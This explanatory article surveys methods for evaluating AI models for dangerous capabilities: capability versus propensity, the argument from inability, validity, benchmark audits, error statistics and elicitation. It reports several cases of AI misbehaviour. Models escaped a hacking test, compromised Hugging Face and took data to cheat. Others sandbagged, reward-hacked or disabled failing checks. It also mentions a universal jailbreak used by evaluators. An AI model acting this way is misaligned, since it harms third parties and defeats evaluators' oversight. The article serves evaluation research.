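# Evaluating AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities: Which Methods Researchers Trust, and Why

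## What these evaluations try to establish

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, guiding someone through making a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research with little human help. AI companies run these tests on their own models before release. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere also run them, as do independent research groups. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what protections to put around it.

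Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model could help a terrorist release a pathogen. They have to run a smaller, safer test and infer the danger from the result. That inference can go wrong at several points, even when the test runs as planned.

### Capability, propensity and effect

A capability is what a model can do with a good set-up and real effort. For example, a model may be able to break into a server it has no permission to enter when someone gives it a terminal, some hacking tools and an instruction to get in. A propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way under given conditions, whether or not anyone asked for the behaviour. The same model, asked only to repair a failed backup, might break into the server as a shortcut on three runs out of a hundred. An effect is a change in the world, or in what people can do, that comes from the model's being available, such as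 a rise in successful break-ins at real companies because the model went on sale.

A model's capabilities don't determine how it behaves unasked or how much harm follows its release. A model may be excellent at breaking into computer systems on request and never do so unasked. Break-ins may not increase after its release because criminals already had tools as good, or because defenders used the same model to find and fix the vulnerabilities first. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the related point that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned (it obediently helps a criminal) and misaligned without being dangerous. Sometimes a model is both. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their closed environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which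 nobody had given them as a target. By OpenAI's preliminary account, they took information that helped them cheat on the test.

European regulators have written the distinction into their guidance. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to evaluating a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or effects". Affordances are the circumstances that shape what a model can bring about, such as its access to tools or the amount of human oversight.

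Distinguishing capability from propensity also matters when interpreting scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which will probably do worse at persuasion tasks than its skills would allow. An evaluator who saw only the score would conclude that it lacked the ability. The paper addresses this mathematically. Standard models of test performance treat success as an S-shaped function of ability minus difficulty, so more ability always helps, whereas too much of a propensity can hurt as badly as too little. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which builds on this work, gives each test item a lower and an upper bound for the propensity and estimates where a model sits on the scale from its pattern of successes and failures. The scales tried so far include risk aversion and introversion,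 which are only distantly related to dangerous behavior such as breaking into servers.

### From a test result to a decision

An evaluation has five parts: the model; the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model carry out a task; the tasks; a scorer that turns the model's output into a number; and something to compare that number with. In hacking tests the task is often a "capture the flag" challenge, in which evaluators hide a string of characters in a target system and the scorer checks whether the model found it. Written answers are harder to score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes rubrics written by domain experts, a second model that grades against them, and human scores to calibrate the grader. The institute compares results with those of other leading models or of people. Human results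 can depend on small choices, such as whether participants may use the internet, how much time they get, and whether they are paid to try hard. Changing any of the other four parts may change the score even if the model stays the same.

A score is evidence of danger only when paired with a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause what harm, by which steps, with the AI model's help. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example in which an AI model raises a person without technical expertise to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity, and that person attacks critical national infrastructure. The choice of actor makes a large difference to the assessment. CSIS compares an actor's resources to a ladder on which a state starts with most of the rungs in place and a novice with few. An AI model can explain uranium enrichment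 to either actor, but it can't provide the centrifuges needed to do it.

Developers turn threat models into capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company has said it will add protections or hold back a model. The larger companies publish these thresholds in their safety frameworks. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a typical threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, a company can start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones. If the model scores below an older model that the company judged safe, that may be enough. Otherwise, the company can test whether the model removes a particular bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill.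 If no bottleneck is left, the company can simulate a long stretch of the attack, with and without the model, and measure how much more often people succeed with it.

A weakness of many thresholds is that they are written in words such as "significant help", which don't specify a test score. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to measurable tiers and a safety margin, partly in case their tests have missed some of what the model can do. The AI Security Institute sensibly aims to decide in advance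 which results would count as crossing a threshold. Otherwise, someone has to make that judgement after seeing the scores.

The evidence itself comes from six families of method:

- Question sets put written problems to a model and score its answers.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach.
- Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks on which it can attempt an attack from start to finish.
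- Trials with human users compare people who have the model with people who have only the earlier tools, usually a search engine. The difference is called uplift.
- Behavioural scenarios put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record how often it does.
- Field evidence comes from incidents, usage data and investigations inside companies.

The first three mostly measure capability, and behavioural scenarios measure propensity. Only human trials and field evidence get near to effects.

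### The argument from a failed test

For some years, the standard case for releasing a model was that it was safe because it had failed tests for dangerous capabilities and so lacked them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, observed that developers' safety plans left the assumptions behind this argument unstated, and proposed that regulators require developers to state and defend them. The argument, known as the argument from inability, needs four premises.

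1. The tasks represent the capability.
2. The set-up drew it out.
3. The score reflects real effort on the intended task.
4. The result carries over outside the test.

In a hacking example from Goemans and colleagues, an imagined developer gives a model two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. The developer also measures how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. If the model cannot raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that this route to harm is not a concern.

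*The tasks represent the capability.* Barnett and Thiergart set a strict condition for treating a model's failure on a test as evidence that it can't carry out a real attack: success on the test must be necessary for success in the attack. This is hard to meet, because the condition fails if even one route to the target doesn't require the tested skill. The AI Security Institute has found that performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about another. A developer that wants to release its model also has an incentive to pick tasks on which the model does badly.

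Evaluators try to establish that their set-up drew out the model's capabilities. How hard they must work at elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance, depends on the threat they are worried about. An amateur attacker will not build an elaborate harness, so a modest effort may be enough. A state might train the model further on a private database of vulnerabilities that the evaluators have never seen. If the worry is a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker whose efforts evaluators can use as a standard. They would then have to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify a claim that they had.

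*The score reflects real effort on the intended task.* A model may fail because it refused a request that looked harmful, or because the test software had a bug. It may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. Goemans and colleagues considered the models of late 2024 very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but still included the possibility in their argument because careful prompting and tool setup can't rule it out.

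Using an evaluation to judge real-world risk assumes that the result carries over outside the test. If a model gets 60% of a question set right, it will probably get about 60% of further questions from the same set right. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that real targets do not come from that set. The result may also become outdated. After release, users write better harnesses and connect the model to new tools, so the system that somebody misuses a year later may be much stronger than the one that failed the test.

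Even if all four hold, the conclusion covers only the threat models that somebody thought of. For novel kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues could offer only monitoring after release and a plan for withdrawing the model. They conceded that harm might occur before the company responds, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

### Why low and high scores differ as evidence

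A low score can accurately record what a model achieved in one setup and still greatly underestimate what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case involving CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When a project named Naptime gave the same model a new harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

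The logic is easy to put in numbers. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let *m* be the chance that a capable model fails anyway because of a poor set-up. Assume that an incapable model always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model is capable is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If a model is as likely as not to be dangerous, and a careless harness misses the capability 40% of the time, then a model that fails the test still has about a 29% probability of being dangerous. If the harness misses the capability only 5% of the time, that probability falls to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the strength of a low score as evidence of safety depends almost entirely on the miss rate, *m*, which evaluators have no principled way to measure.

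Unlike a failure, a single pass is conclusive if an incapable model cannot pass. It shows that the model has the capability however clumsy the harness was, and better elicitation could only raise the score. This is why Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one. Evaluators do need to check that an incapable model could not have passed. The model may have seen the answers during training, or evaluators may have tuned the harness on the same tasks they later scored. The model may also have engaged in reward hacking, getting a high score by a shortcut that does not show the intended ability. Suppose, in the same example with the careless harness, that an incapable model could pass one time in five by such means. A pass would then leave the probability of real capability at 75%, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Evaluators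 can often settle the question by reading the record of what the model did, and this is easier after a pass than after a failure because they can examine how the model succeeded.

A shortcut that a model takes during a test can itself be evidence of a dangerous capability. A model that breaks into another company to get help with its test invalidates its score, but also demonstrates a capability that is arguably more alarming than the one being tested.

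How much a success proves also depends on the claim. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partially present, or robustly present. It suggests writing "model *f* has capability *g* over domain *A*" as *f*|<sub>*A*</sub> ≈ *g*, meaning that on inputs from *A* the model behaves approximately as something with that capability would. One success cannot establish this across all of *A*, but for many kinds of misuse it does not have to, since an attacker who can retry needs only one working exploit. To show that a capability is absent, the evaluator has to rule out success everywhere in *A*.

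A high score on an evaluation, like a low one, may not carry over to what people can do with the model in practice. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But it also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure, which is a different task from writing a protocol.

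### When models began to pass

The argument from inability dominated in 2023 and 2024 because it was the simplest and because models kept failing the tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected it to fail in the long run, since capabilities that kept growing would eventually cross the thresholds. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, was released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, predicted that inability arguments would fail within the following year.

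A high score on such a test does not prove that a model is dangerous, for the reasons above, but it rules out the easiest way to show that the model is safe. The developer can run harder tests, closer to the actual threat, and hope that the model fails those. Otherwise the developer needs a different argument, and Goemans and colleagues describe two. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do the harm given the safeguards around it, so the evidence has to come from people trying to defeat the safeguards. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could do the harm but will consistently behave well, which is a claim about propensity.

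The second is much harder to support, because the asymmetry is worse here. Researchers can build a scenario in which a model could misbehave without apparent risk of detection, and if it does misbehave, they have learned something definite. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised the test or the scenario may have left out whatever would have prompted misbehaviour. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the field lacked even a theoretical approach to measuring the relevant propensities. Newer scales for traits such as risk aversion begin to measure them, but a model's position on such a scale is far from enough to assure researchers of what it will do with a server it knows how to enter.

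## How to tell whether a test measures what it claims

Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks. Before anyone uses that 30% score to argue for or against releasing the model, they need to know whether the tasks measure hacking ability, whether the software graded them correctly, and how much the score might change if someone reran the test. Psychologists developed much of the vocabulary for these questions because they also measure traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and personality.

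### Kinds of validity

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. The US standards agency NIST gives the example of evaluators who make claims about a model's mathematical reasoning when they have only measured its accuracy on a set of maths problems. To support a claim of construct validity, evaluators can compare the test's tasks with the skills a real attack needs, and compare scores across tests. Models that do well on one hacking test should do well on others (convergent validity), and hacking scores should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). Otherwise the tests may be measuring something general, such as how well a model follows instructions. Comparing scores this way is difficult with AI because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually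 Measure* (2026) adapts the method to fifty-six benchmarks.

A score has *internal validity* if its cause is what evaluators think it is. Evaluators have good reason to trust a score if a reference solution passes, an empty submission fails, and the transcripts show the model working through the tasks as intended. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network that includes Britain, the United States and the EU, describes evidence against a score's validity: models that searched for the answers online, disabled the checks they were failing, or found solution files left in the test environment.

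*External validity* is whether the result holds outside the conditions of the test. This is more likely if the model scores similarly on a more realistic version of the tasks. It is less likely if the score drops sharply when someone rewords the instructions, or if there is any sign that the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

*Predictive validity* is narrower. It is the degree to which scores forecast a later outcome, so the evidence has to come from that outcome. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing test results with what happens after release. For instance, if a benchmark shows that a model's code works but monitoring shows that users misunderstand and misapply it, the benchmark needs a test of legibility. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities want to prevent outcomes such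 as pandemics, so they have to measure more accessible ones, such as how novices perform in a laboratory. The trial that CSIS cited found no significant benefit, which is a reason to doubt that written virus protocols predict much about laboratory work.

A result is *reproducible* if another team gets about the same result using the same model, tasks and settings. The original team has to keep full logs and record the model version, settings and provider. The provider matters because, as NAAIMES warn, two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A reproducible result can still be wrong, since a broken test will reject the same correct answer every time.

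These types of validity correspond fairly closely to the four premises behind the argument from inability. Construct validity is the premise that the tasks represent the capability. Internal validity covers two premises, one about the set-up and one about whether the model made a real effort on the intended task. External and predictive validity concern whether the result carries over beyond the test. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

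### How often benchmarks come with evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for evidence of construct validity in published benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, an AI model cut them to 522, and human readers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper.

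About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of the papers could not tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance.

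The review also found that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get, which can distort results in ways that are easy to overlook. AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model copes with large numbers. A hacking test built from competition puzzles has a similar problem, because whoever wrote each puzzle made sure it had a solution.

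The percentages are less reliable than they look. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and much of the testing for dangerous capabilities uses such benchmarks. The review is better evidence about common practice in the field than about any particular safety test.

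### Human baselines

A model's score of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how people score on the same tasks. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew up a checklist from the literature on measurement and applied it to 115 human baselines in AI evaluations. They concluded that existing baselines were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons, even though people often use them to call models superhuman. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists recurring faults found in such reviews: small samples or samples of whoever was available, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no reporting of uncertainty.

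Two newer benchmarks show how much a human baseline depends on the way it is collected. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the model, and the best attempt became the baseline. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, also had two people attempt each task. They had a soft limit of four hours and could use an assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the model they were being compared with.

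Taking the better of two attempts sets a higher bar than taking the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so a model could match the typical expert and still appear to fall short. Letting people use the model they are competing against also changes what the test measures. It becomes a useful test of whether a person adds anything to the model, but it doesn't show what people could do before the model existed.

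The choice of people to recruit for a human baseline depends on the threat model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI. That sample suits questions about human-level ability in general. To test whether a model will raise a novice to the level of an apprentice hacker, evaluators need novices and apprentices. When evaluators can't run a human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models, and a justification for using it.

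### Two audits of coding tests

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report from a real open-source project and has to repair the code. Hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 with 500 tasks, selected from 1,699 candidates after three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI tracks progress on this kind of autonomous software engineering under its safety framework, so errors in the benchmark can affect safety decisions.

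OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks, despite the earlier screening:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the description didn't specify. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
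- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which the auditors chose because o3, a strong model, struggled with them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If none of those can be solved from the description alone, a model that has never seen the answers should score no higher than about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a slowdown that close to the ceiling is weak evidence that models had stopped improving. The audit was also unlikely to catch tests that accept wrong answers, since it concentrated on tasks that o3 tended to fail.

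OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. An independent audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they include tasks whose tests were too lax. Without those, its two reviews come to about 23% and 25%.

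Yet the leading pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If roughly a quarter of the tasks have requirements that nobody could infer from the description, a model with nothing else to go on should struggle to get past 77%. Some of the passes probably came from lucky guesses or from knowledge of the original solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

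Overly strict tests make a model look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous error when a developer wants to argue that the model lacks a capability. Lax tests and leaked answers make it look stronger than it is. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can produce a plausible score without anyone knowing whether it is too high or too low.

### Contamination and saturation

Contamination means that a model saw the test's questions or answers during training. OpenAI looked for it in SWE-bench Verified by giving GPT-5 the answers and having it spend up to fifteen turns per task trying to get three other models to reproduce them. Another AI model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash supplied wording from the description and the exact fix, including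 the line numbers.

Contamination can be hard to separate from ordinary knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter was added in version 4.1 of the software. A human programmer who had read the release notes would have had the same advantage, but solving the task wasn't evidence that the model could work out what to do from the bug report. A benchmark can also lose its value without any leak. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers who keep trying to improve on a popular test end up selecting methods that suit that test in particular.

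A test is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. This usually happens because the models have solved nearly every task, but scores on SWE-bench Verified levelled off partly because many of the remaining tasks were faulty. If its tasks are sound, a saturated test can still show that a model has reached a given level, but not how far a newer model has gone beyond it.

Newly written tasks help with both problems, at least for a while. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, models scored significantly lower than they had on the originals, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. Evaluators can also keep new tasks private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on blind datasets, and OpenAI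 has domain experts write the tasks for its GDPval benchmark in private. If the tasks have to be public, evaluators can password-protect the files or add a canary string, a unique marker that developers can search for to find the material and remove it from training data.

Keeping a test private prevents outsiders from checking its tasks. The independent auditor of SWE-bench Pro could find its faulty tasks only because they were public, and a private test may have just as many. Publishing a sample and holding back the rest seems a reasonable compromise.

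### What 12 out of 40 shows

Even if all forty hacking tasks are sound, they are a small sample of the tasks that the evaluators could have written. For a success rate *p* on *n* unrelated tasks, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.072.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, so it runs from roughly 16% to 44%. If a developer had set its threshold at 40%, this test could not show whether the model's true score was above or below it.

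The standard error formula breaks down when a model fails every task, which is the result that matters most to an argument from inability. It gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to fail. A better method is to calculate the success rate at which a model would still have a 5% chance of failing all forty tasks, which is about 7%. So a model that solved none of the forty might still solve one similar task in fourteen.

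Running each task several times helps, but less than one might hope. The variation in single-attempt scores, *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.21, has two parts. One part, *B*, comes from some tasks being harder than others. The other, *W*, comes from the model succeeding on some attempts at a task and failing on others. With *k* attempts at each task, the standard error becomes

√((*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*).

More attempts per task shrink only *W*. If the two parts are equal, five attempts per task narrow the interval to about 19% to 41%, and even unlimited attempts would leave it at 20% to 40%. Evaluators who treat the 200 attempts as 200 separate tasks will report an interval of 24% to 36%, which is much too narrow.

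Related tasks cause the opposite problem. Suppose the forty tasks come from eight computer networks, with five tasks on each, and a model that solves one task on a network tends to solve the others. If the correlation between tasks on the same network is 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be if the tasks were unrelated, so the forty tasks carry about as much information as thirteen unrelated ones.

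| Design (all with a 30% success rate) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each of 40 unrelated tasks | 16% to 44% |
| Five attempts at each, with *B* and *W* equal | 19% to 41% |
| The same 200 attempts, wrongly treated as separate tasks | 24% to 36% |
| One attempt at each of 40 tasks in eight related groups | 5% to 55% |

The split between *B* and *W* also affects how much of a threat a model poses. One model might solve the same twelve tasks every time and never solve the rest, while another might have a 30% chance of solving each task. Both average 30%, but an attacker can often try again, and with five independent tries at each task the second model would solve about 83% of them at least once. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton, argues that evaluators should routinely run every task several times (the researchers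 use five runs) and report the variation on each task. In their tests of 14 models, the same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions.

### What mixed models add

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators often report one accuracy figure without specifying which of two quantities it estimates. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on these particular forty tasks. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all tasks of the kind these forty represent. The intervals in the table are for generalized accuracy, which is nearly always the relevant measure for claims about danger. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of tasks adds no error, so with five attempts each and an equal split the interval would be narrower, at 25.5% to 34.5%.

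The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have used for a long time. In the simplest version, the chance *p* that model *i* solves task *j* depends on the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

log(*p*<sub>*ij*</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>)) = ability<sub>*i*</sub> − difficulty<sub>*j*</sub>.

One statistical method treats task difficulties as draws from a wider population of tasks and estimates all the parameters together. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. It gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower uncertainty intervals.

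It also separates variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On questions about reading simple tables, the models did better on some questions than others but were fairly consistent on any given question. On questions about whether an argument was logically valid, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty levels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to which questions were difficult for the models. Either people and models find different questions difficult, or the writers' labels were wrong.

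The extra precision depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies, and the method can only partly check these assumptions. It also works best with results from many models, because those results show which tasks are hard. An evaluator with one new model and forty new tasks has much less data for estimating difficulty. The AI Security Institute has built a related tool, HiBayES, for results that come in nested groups, such as repeated attempts at questions within subject areas. The institute warns that evaluators who ignore this structure may overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

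### Checking an automated grader

All of this assumes that the answers were marked correctly. When a second AI model grades written answers, NAAIMES advise checking its marks against human judgements on a representative sample. Experts should grade the sample without seeing the AI's marks. The sample should include answers from every model under test, because a grader can be accurate overall and still favour one model's style.

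Simple agreement can mislead. If experts pass 10 answers out of 100, a grader that fails everything agrees with them 90% of the time and is worthless. Evaluators therefore often use a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the grader that fails everything, both kinds of agreement are 90%, so κ is zero.

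Experts also disagree with each other, and evaluators need to know how much before they blame the grader. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined language-processing papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they often left out basic facts about their human ratings, such as how the raters were recruited or how well they agreed. Answer keys can also be wrong. The Princeton researchers found that the key for a customer-service benchmark marked some agents wrong when they were right, which made them look overconfident. On a subset of tasks without the known errors, almost every agent's predictions of its own success were more accurate.

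A grader with a consistent bias can still be useful if evaluators correct for the bias. Suppose the grader passes 30% of 1,000 answers, and experts regrade a random 100 of them. If the grader passed 32 of those 100 and the experts passed 26, the grader's pass rate is about six percentage points too high, and a better estimate for all 1,000 is 24%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and NAAIMES suggests it as one way to make automated grading more reliable. The corrected estimate still has a margin of error, which depends mainly on how many answers the experts regrade and how often they disagree with the grader.

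## Drawing out what a model can do

A test with sound tasks and accurate marking can still underestimate a model if it is set up poorly, as CyberSecEval 2 at first did with GPT-4 Turbo. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore runs elicitation experiments in all its major risk areas. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that found gains from elicitation comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute.

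### From a better prompt to a modified model

Suppose an evaluator gives a model forty hacking tasks, each with a one-line instruction, and it solves few of them. The prompt is the easiest thing to change. The evaluator reads the transcripts, clarifies whatever the model misunderstood, and perhaps tells it to plan before acting or to split the task into parts. Raising the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, usually helps too, though NAAIMES notes that it also costs more and the benefit varies by subject.

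Tools matter a great deal in hacking because a model without a command line can only describe an attack. The harness determines what happens between steps, such as whether the model sees the error message from a failed command and can try again. A long attack can overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Some harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, so testing without it would have underestimated the model.

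Evaluators can also allow more attempts at each task, or a larger budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Unlike these changes, fine-tuning alters the model itself by training it further on examples of the task. Evaluators may also ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability.

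How much a test should use these techniques depends on the attacker in the threat model. AISI's protocol distinguishes attackers by their skill with the techniques, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power.

| Change to the set-up | What an attacker would need to match it |
|---|---|
| Better prompts | Patience, and enough knowledge to recognise a good answer |
| More reasoning, attempts or tokens | Money, though often not much |
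| Tools and a harness | Programming skill, or a harness that somebody else has published |
| Fine-tuning | A developer that offers it as a service, or a copy of the model's weights |
| No refusals | A way past the safeguards, or the weights and the skill to retrain the model |

A model's refusals may not stop a skilled attacker. When AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. According to OpenAI, they used Codex, its coding agent, to build a harness that applied the jailbreak throughout long interactions. A test meant to cover skilled attackers should therefore use a model that doesn't refuse. The same test would overstate what a novice could get from the model, at least until someone published a jailbreak.

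### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

An evaluator who tries many set-ups needs some way to tell a real improvement from a lucky one. In guidance from July 2026, NAAIMES recommend dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap:

1. An exploratory set of two to five tasks, for reading transcripts by hand and finding obvious problems.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts, settings and other choices.
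3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final score only.

With forty tasks, that might mean three, twenty-nine and eight. The evaluator doesn't look at the eight until every setting is fixed. Until then, they log each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, and record the settings they abandoned. AISI's protocol also calls for a baseline, a pilot study, and reports of what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

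NAAIMES calls tuning on the final tasks "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Suppose an evaluator skips the split, tries twenty prompts on all forty tasks and reports the best score. Suppose also that the model's true success rate on these tasks is 30% with every prompt. If half the variation in single-attempt scores comes from luck, as in the earlier example, each prompt's score has a standard error of √(0.105/40), or about 5 percentage points. The highest of twenty such scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, at nearly 40%. The extra ten points come from picking the luckiest prompt and would disappear on new tasks. A prompt may also score well because it contains hints that happen to suit only these forty tasks.

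An inflated score could lead a developer to hold back a harmless model, and it makes comparisons with other models unfair.

Splitting a small set of tasks leaves too few to estimate the success rate precisely. At a 30% success rate, eight tasks give a 95% interval from roughly zero to 62%, which is too wide to be very useful. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. An evaluator with only forty good tasks would probably do better to tune on similar public ones and save all forty for the score. Tasks on the same simulated network should also stay in the same set, so that the evaluator doesn't tune on near-copies of the final tasks.

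The guidance covers automatically graded tests. Agent tasks are formally outside its scope, but NAAIMES says the practices also apply to many of them.

### What a larger budget buys

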